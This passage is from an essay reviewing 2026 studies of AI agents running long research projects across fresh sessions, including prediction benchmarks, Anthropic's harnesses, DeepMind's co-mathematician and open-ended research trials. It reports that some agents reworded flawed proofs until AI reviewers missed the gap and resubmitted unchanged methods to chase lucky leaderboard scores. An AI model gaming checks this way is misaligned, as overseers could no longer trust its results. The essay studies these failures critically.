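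The researchers also trained the model to write out its reasoning before each answer, using explanations it had produced itself. Its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when it was trained on the results alone. The explanations were probably poor, because the model that produced them was little better than chance to begin with. Still, as in Goldberg's work with the clinicians, a system learned to make useful judgments from past cases without anyone stating the reasons.

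Newer models do much better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to working machine learning programs and tried each one. For example, in a program that identified the author of a text, a model suggested adding a second classifier and averaging the two sets of predictions, which reduced the error measure from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models saw each idea and its code, but not the outcome, and predicted the new score.

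| Model | Direction of the change right | Share of the variation explained (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 |

Under simple assumptions, the researchers calculate that a laboratory that always tried the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70% of the gain from the best available idea. Whether a change would raise or lower the score may have been easier to guess than it usually is in research. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse so that the set would be balanced, while real researchers try only changes they hope will help.

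Judgment also varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for changes to a program that detects abusive comments and 0.39 for one that identifies dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A generally competent successor may therefore still have poor judgment on a particular project.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change turned out to be large, Opus 5.5 had on average predicted about 61% of its size. But any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would underestimate the largest changes, because they are partly the ones nobody could foresee. For deciding what to try, it is more useful to know how large changes turn out to be when the model predicts large ones. The published figures imply that these changes were about 80% as large as Opus 5.5 had predicted (0.49 divided by 0.61), so it slightly overestimated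 them.

### Adding the records of past experiments

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much such predictions improve when the model can read about earlier experiments. They assembled 2,653 records, each with the starting setup, the change made and the result. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the results of experiments it hadn't seen, with and without records from the same project. The table shows how well its ranking of the experiments matched the true ranking, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

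| Kind of research | Records supplied | Without records | With records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching mathematics to a small model | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Training a model to program | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Records helped more than extra thinking did. In the first of these projects, Opus 5 scored 0.65 without records at its best thinking setting and 0.89 with them at its lowest. Of the 13 models tested on this project, the weakest with records did slightly better than the strongest without. Simpler statistical methods using the same records did worse than Opus 5 in all five projects, so the model was probably combining the records with prior knowledge.

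This result is encouraging for a chain of short-lived instances. The records contain only facts, so the model's judgment improved without anyone having to put their own judgment into words. Kuhn would have expected people to learn from cases this way. But the experiment doesn't show that cases work better than advice, because no model got a page of rules or a colleague's brief instead.

It suggests that the invented researcher should keep the score of every combination of layers she tried, not just the sentence "averaging several layers didn't work". A successor with a new way of combining layers could then compare it with each earlier attempt. Wang and colleagues also recommend keeping records of experiments that brought no improvement.

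Records from other projects helped too, though less, raising the average score from 0.63 to 0.73 across five projects on training language models. They can also mislead. In one case, most of the earlier projects had benefited from variants of an optimizer called Muon, so a simple statistical method predicted that a new project would too. The change made the new project's results worse because its starting setup already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted this result almost exactly without any records. A record should therefore state the conditions of the experiment as well as the outcome.

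All these tests start with a specific proposal and end with a score. The researcher's three strange answers come earlier, when nobody has proposed an experiment and it isn't clear what a good outcome would be. Testing a model's judgment at that stage would require a collection of anomalies with a record of what each turned out to mean. To build one, a laboratory would have to follow up anomalies chosen at random, as it would with dead leads.

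## Reports from AI systems doing long research projects

The models in those prediction tests judged experiments that somebody else had proposed. In a long project, an agent also has to decide what to try next and when to stop. Several companies and research groups have let agents work on one problem for days, using files to carry the work from one instance to the next, and have described what the agents did badly. None of these reports compares a project carried on through briefs with the same project done in one unbroken run, so they can't show how many of the agents' errors came from handovers.

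### Files for engineers without a memory

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares agents on a long programming project to engineers who work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. (A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and controls what it reads.) According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of Anthropic's work, this lack of memory led agents to leave features unfinished, repeat work or declare the project complete too soon.

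Anthropic's remedy was the system mentioned at the start, in which a first agent prepares files for all the later ones. According to a conference page from AI Engineer, these are a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests, a progress file, a setup script, and a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code. The team wrote the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite the list in that format.

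Most of this is fact rather than judgment. The feature list also conveys some judgment, since every later instance can learn from it what remains to be done and what counts as finished, but someone has to be able to write it on the first day. That is possible for one of Anthropic's examples, a copy of the chat program Slack, because the original shows what the copy needs. Nobody could have written such a list for the invented researcher's project, because her three strange scores had not yet appeared.

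InfoQ (2026) describes a later version in which separate agents plan, produce and evaluate the work. Anthropic found that this helped with subjective assessments, which no test can settle. People still have to set the criteria and check that the evaluating agent applies them sensibly, so they write part of their judgment into the evaluator's instructions instead of the brief.

Developers have also changed their minds about when a fresh start is better than compaction. In its post on Managed Agents, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish tasks as its context window filled up, so the company changed the harness to start a fresh instance. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and the fresh starts became "dead weight". This is the closest these reports come to comparing handovers with continuous work, but it concerns one model's tendency to stop early, and Anthropic gives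 no figures for how well either arrangement preserved what the model had learned.

### Keeping failed proofs

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind built for research mathematicians. A coordinating agent agrees on a question and goals with the user. It then sets up a workstream for each goal, in which other agents search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. All the agents save their work to a shared file system. The system permanently keeps failed attempts so that the user and the coordinator can take them into account when planning new work.

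A presentation describes a group by listing generators and the equations they satisfy. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on the open question of whether every finite group has a presentation in which removing any one equation would make the group infinite. The workstream first looked for presentations that lack this property. It found some but determined that they didn't settle the question, because the same group has many presentations. An AI reviewer then identified a possible way to prove that the answer is yes. The workstream wrote up the proof, a reviewer found a gap in it, and the system marked the attempt as incorrect.

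Lackenby read it anyway and found a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it. When he read the reviewer's objection, he realized he knew how to fill the gap, and the answer to the question did turn out to be yes.

A brief containing only "proof attempted, gap found" would have left out this strategy. The full write-up and the objection were enough for Lackenby, who knew the field well, but the system had the same text and hadn't filled the gap. The write-up preserved the strategy, but Lackenby himself judged that it was still worth pursuing. We can't infer from one showcase success how often a failed attempt will prove this useful, and Zheng's team reports that other mathematicians found the system less useful.

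Another user, Gergely Bérczi, gave the system something close to a research brief. In a note, he explained the background to several conjectures, the known methods, and his attempts with AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system. Those attempts had failed on the harder cases but had produced hints of a useful formula. The system given the note produced proofs of two of the conjectures, which mathematicians were still checking when the paper appeared. Nobody ran the system without the note, so we can't tell how much the note contributed.

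A third mathematician, Semon Rezchikov, valued the system for reaching a dead end quickly. He said he dropped an approach that he could otherwise have spent a week on. Dropping it saved him time only if the approach would have failed.

Zheng and colleagues write that when an agent working alone meets a difficulty nobody planned for, its judgment about what to do is "far behind human capabilities and expectations". Their system therefore asks the user for help. In their worked example, a search takes too long, and the coordinator asks for a mathematical intuition about how to narrow it. The system ran on Gemini 3.1, and newer models may need help less often.

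They also found that an agent unable to repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps rewriting it until the AI reviewers no longer detect the flaw. This was rare, but it means that an argument a brief calls "reviewed and accepted" may still contain an error that is harder to find than it was in the first draft.

The system solved 48% of 48 very hard problems, compared with 19% for the Gemini model it was built on. But the system also had parallel agents, reviewers and much more computing, so the difference doesn't measure the value of keeping records.

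### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that, without knowing the right answers, raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

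The agents did all the engineering, except that people had to fix one bug in the harness. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. But they gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (a rejection) and the detector paper 1 out of 6 (a strong rejection). The table lists the five faults that Kirgis's team found in the agents' logs.

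| Fault | What happened | What the agents had been told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misjudging what good research requires | One agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but settled on the first after five | To explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient |
| Responding to criticism without new ideas | They added caveats and made smaller claims | To get regular reviews from another agent and from outside AI tools |
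| Failing to abandon a weak approach | The detector agent rejected six ideas in 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector was possible | To produce a paper; they had no option to report that they had none |
| Misusing time and money | Both left more than half of the money for model use unspent | That they could check their budgets at any time and should use what remained |
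| Forgetting instructions | Both papers were too long, and one agent never used its paid review | The length limits, and that they had one paid review each |

The first three are faults of judgment, and the third is the most serious for a chain of instances. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, said that going from a few failed signals to "there are no signals" was a "proof by example" fallacy. If that conclusion had been in a brief, every successor would have read that the whole question was not worth pursuing.

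Nguyen also wrote that the signals the agent tried don't work in Nguyen's own experience either. So at least one reviewer already knew this, and a few sentences could have saved the agent from trying them. The original authors had deliberately left out any hint about promising approaches, because the study was testing what agents could do by themselves. The agents were therefore like a successor that receives the research question and some background, but nothing its predecessor learned. Their failure shows how much judgment such a successor lacks, but not whether a good brief could have supplied it.

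Two details suggest limits to what a brief can do. In trial runs, the agents had settled on an approach too early, so the researchers added a rule about how long to explore. The agents acknowledged the rule and later ignored it. Ryle's distinction between knowing a rule and knowing how to apply it could explain this, but more simply, the agents may have forgotten the rule as the harness compacted their working record, which Kirgis and colleagues blame for the forgotten instructions in general.

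The agents' response to the AI reviews is harder to explain as forgetting, because they had the criticism in writing. The reviews covered many of the problems that the human reviewers named, including the reliance on small, hand-picked examples, but they listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and couldn't tell which ones mattered.

The bug in the harness also caused unplanned handovers, forcing a new session 14 times in the detector project and five times in the personality project. Each time, the agent lost what was in its context window and had to continue from its project files. Kirgis's team doubts that the interruptions mattered much, since the two papers had similar faults. But the projects were about different questions, and there was no uninterrupted run to compare them with.

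When the researchers gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw most of the same faults. But the model found and used real data of the right kind, which the first agent had hardly done. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for the writing.

The reviewers had worked for months on their own answers and knew that AI agents had written the papers. They also co-authored the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Two projects are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the reviewers' complaints are specific, and the team has published the reviews so that others can check them.

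Its members disagree about the cause of the failures. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they got locked into an early conclusion. If the second group is right, short-lived instances could help as well as harm, because a fresh instance hasn't spent days defending a weak idea. The agents could have started a helper with an empty context window, but they rarely used one to begin again. A chain of short-lived instances would make such restarts routine, though a brief can pass a fixation on to the next instance.

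The same paper mentions an experiment in which Epoch AI let leading models play a complex board game and keep notes on what they had learned. After 30 games, they played no better. A board game gives feedback much sooner than research does, so this casts doubt on whether models can already turn experience into useful notes. The result doesn't show whether the notes were poor or the models failed to apply good ones.

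### Alignment research with a quick score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in a project where every attempt got a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to look for ways to train small language models out of bad habits such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each of ten such problems for up to 48 hours. Training a model with a proposed method took about 30 minutes, and a separate program then tested the model.

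Each attempt began in a fresh session, and knowledge passed between sessions in several ways:

- Each agent kept a memory file of what it had tried and how each attempt had scored.
- All five could read a shared forum with the results and code of every attempt, and a leaderboard that ranked them.
- Four other agents had written a survey of earlier research, with instructions for repeating each method and notes on when it would help.
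- Before each attempt, the agent wrote a short paper explaining the method and the reasons for trying it. The system froze the text before anyone saw the result, so the agent couldn't change its reasons afterwards.

The frozen papers would be useful in any chain of instances, because a successor could compare what its predecessors expected with what happened and learn something about how far to trust their expectations.

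For all ten problems, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents beat the best human method after about six hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because each researcher had up to eight hours and one attempt, with no chance to revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

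Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing some of them and repeating the work on sycophancy. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved. Without the forum, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and without the literature survey, from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two scores for the complete system differ by about as much as the forum seemed to contribute, so chance could explain much of these drops. They report no comparison in which they removed the memory files or let an agent work in one long session, so their results don't show how much the fresh starts hurt performance.

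A leaderboard can also mislead the next reader. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these reached the top three on its leaderboard. Honest repeats can get lucky too, so a later instance that saw only the best score would overestimate the method. It would be less likely to make this mistake if it also saw the number of attempts behind each score, much as Collins's count of runs would help a physicist measuring sapphire.

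The agents tended to make similar choices. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, which the researchers trace to the dominant literature. In two further tests, the researchers accepted only methods that another model rated as novel. These methods did at least as well on the scores the agents were trying to improve. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So instances that read the same survey may miss good ideas, though novel methods are not always better.

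Opus 4.8 produced two rejected papers in one study and useful methods in the other, and in both it relied on files to carry its work across new sessions. The results most likely differed because the second study gave it a reliable score soon after each attempt, so it didn't need much judgment about which approaches to abandon. The studies also differed in their questions, harnesses and standards of success, so this comparison is only suggestive.

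### Who chooses the direction

Chen's team also tested whether the agents benefit from a human researcher's sense of which direction to pursue. In 30 runs, the agents started from an idea one of the researchers had written down. They had to try it faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, they chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well.

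This suggests that a good starting idea helps little when an agent can try dozens of alternatives and get a score for each. It is weaker evidence about judgment built up over months on one project, because the researchers had spent at most a day on each idea and had never seen how it performed.

People had also made the larger decisions before any agent started work, choosing the ten problems, the tests that defined success and the side effects that would disqualify a method. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping this division of labour, in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They add that agents have nothing to work towards when a problem is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test.

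Two of the three researchers on that paper have ties to Anthropic, and the company's other evidence about its agents is self-reported too. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself* cites Claude's rising success rate on "open-ended" programming sessions, as judged by a language model. A person may have chosen the task in each session, so the success rate doesn't measure who sets the direction.

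OpenAI's figures for tasks that take people a few hours, given at the start, are also self-reported. In July 2026 the company said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with part of a smaller model's training and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis's team points out that OpenAI's 81-page report on the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this. Saving weeks on work that people have already planned would be valuable, but it isn't evidence that the model could have planned the work.

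### Tacit knowledge of a field

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026) argues that agents lack the tacit knowledge that social scientists have of their field. The paper sorts research tasks by how far people could reduce them to explicit steps and by how much tacit knowledge they require. Zhang concludes that researchers can't simply hand over whole stages, such as analysis or writing, because every stage mixes tasks that suit an agent with tasks that don't. In Zhang's view, agents are fast, thorough and familiar with standard methods, but weak at original theory and at knowing what matters in a field.

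Zhang calls this a conceptual framework and illustrates it with scholar-skill, a set of 26 research routines for Claude Code, but does not test how well agents do each kind of task.

The illustration also shows how much of a field's unwritten knowledge people can put into files. Scholar-skill includes notes on the style of 127 published papers, 32 of them Zhang's own, covering how they open, how they describe a gap in earlier work and how densely they cite. Its simulated reviewers use a table of the top priorities of 22 journals. Scholar-skill also saves its search log after every query, so compaction can't erase it. An experienced sociologist might have called much of this tacit before somebody wrote it down. Zhang's framework would predict that an agent with these notes still can't tell an important question from a dull one.

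The two rejected papers offer a little evidence on both sides. The personality agent studied five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that they looked hand-picked and that the agent should have had a principled basis for choosing them, such as an established model of personality. The agent had read the literature and still chose these traits, as Zhang would expect. But the agent's own final AI review also called them hand-picked, so spotting the problem didn't require a person's knowledge of the field. Africa's suggested remedy took one sentence, which a brief could have included. Researchers could test this further by giving new instances the human reviews, the project files and another six days, then checking whether the next papers are better.
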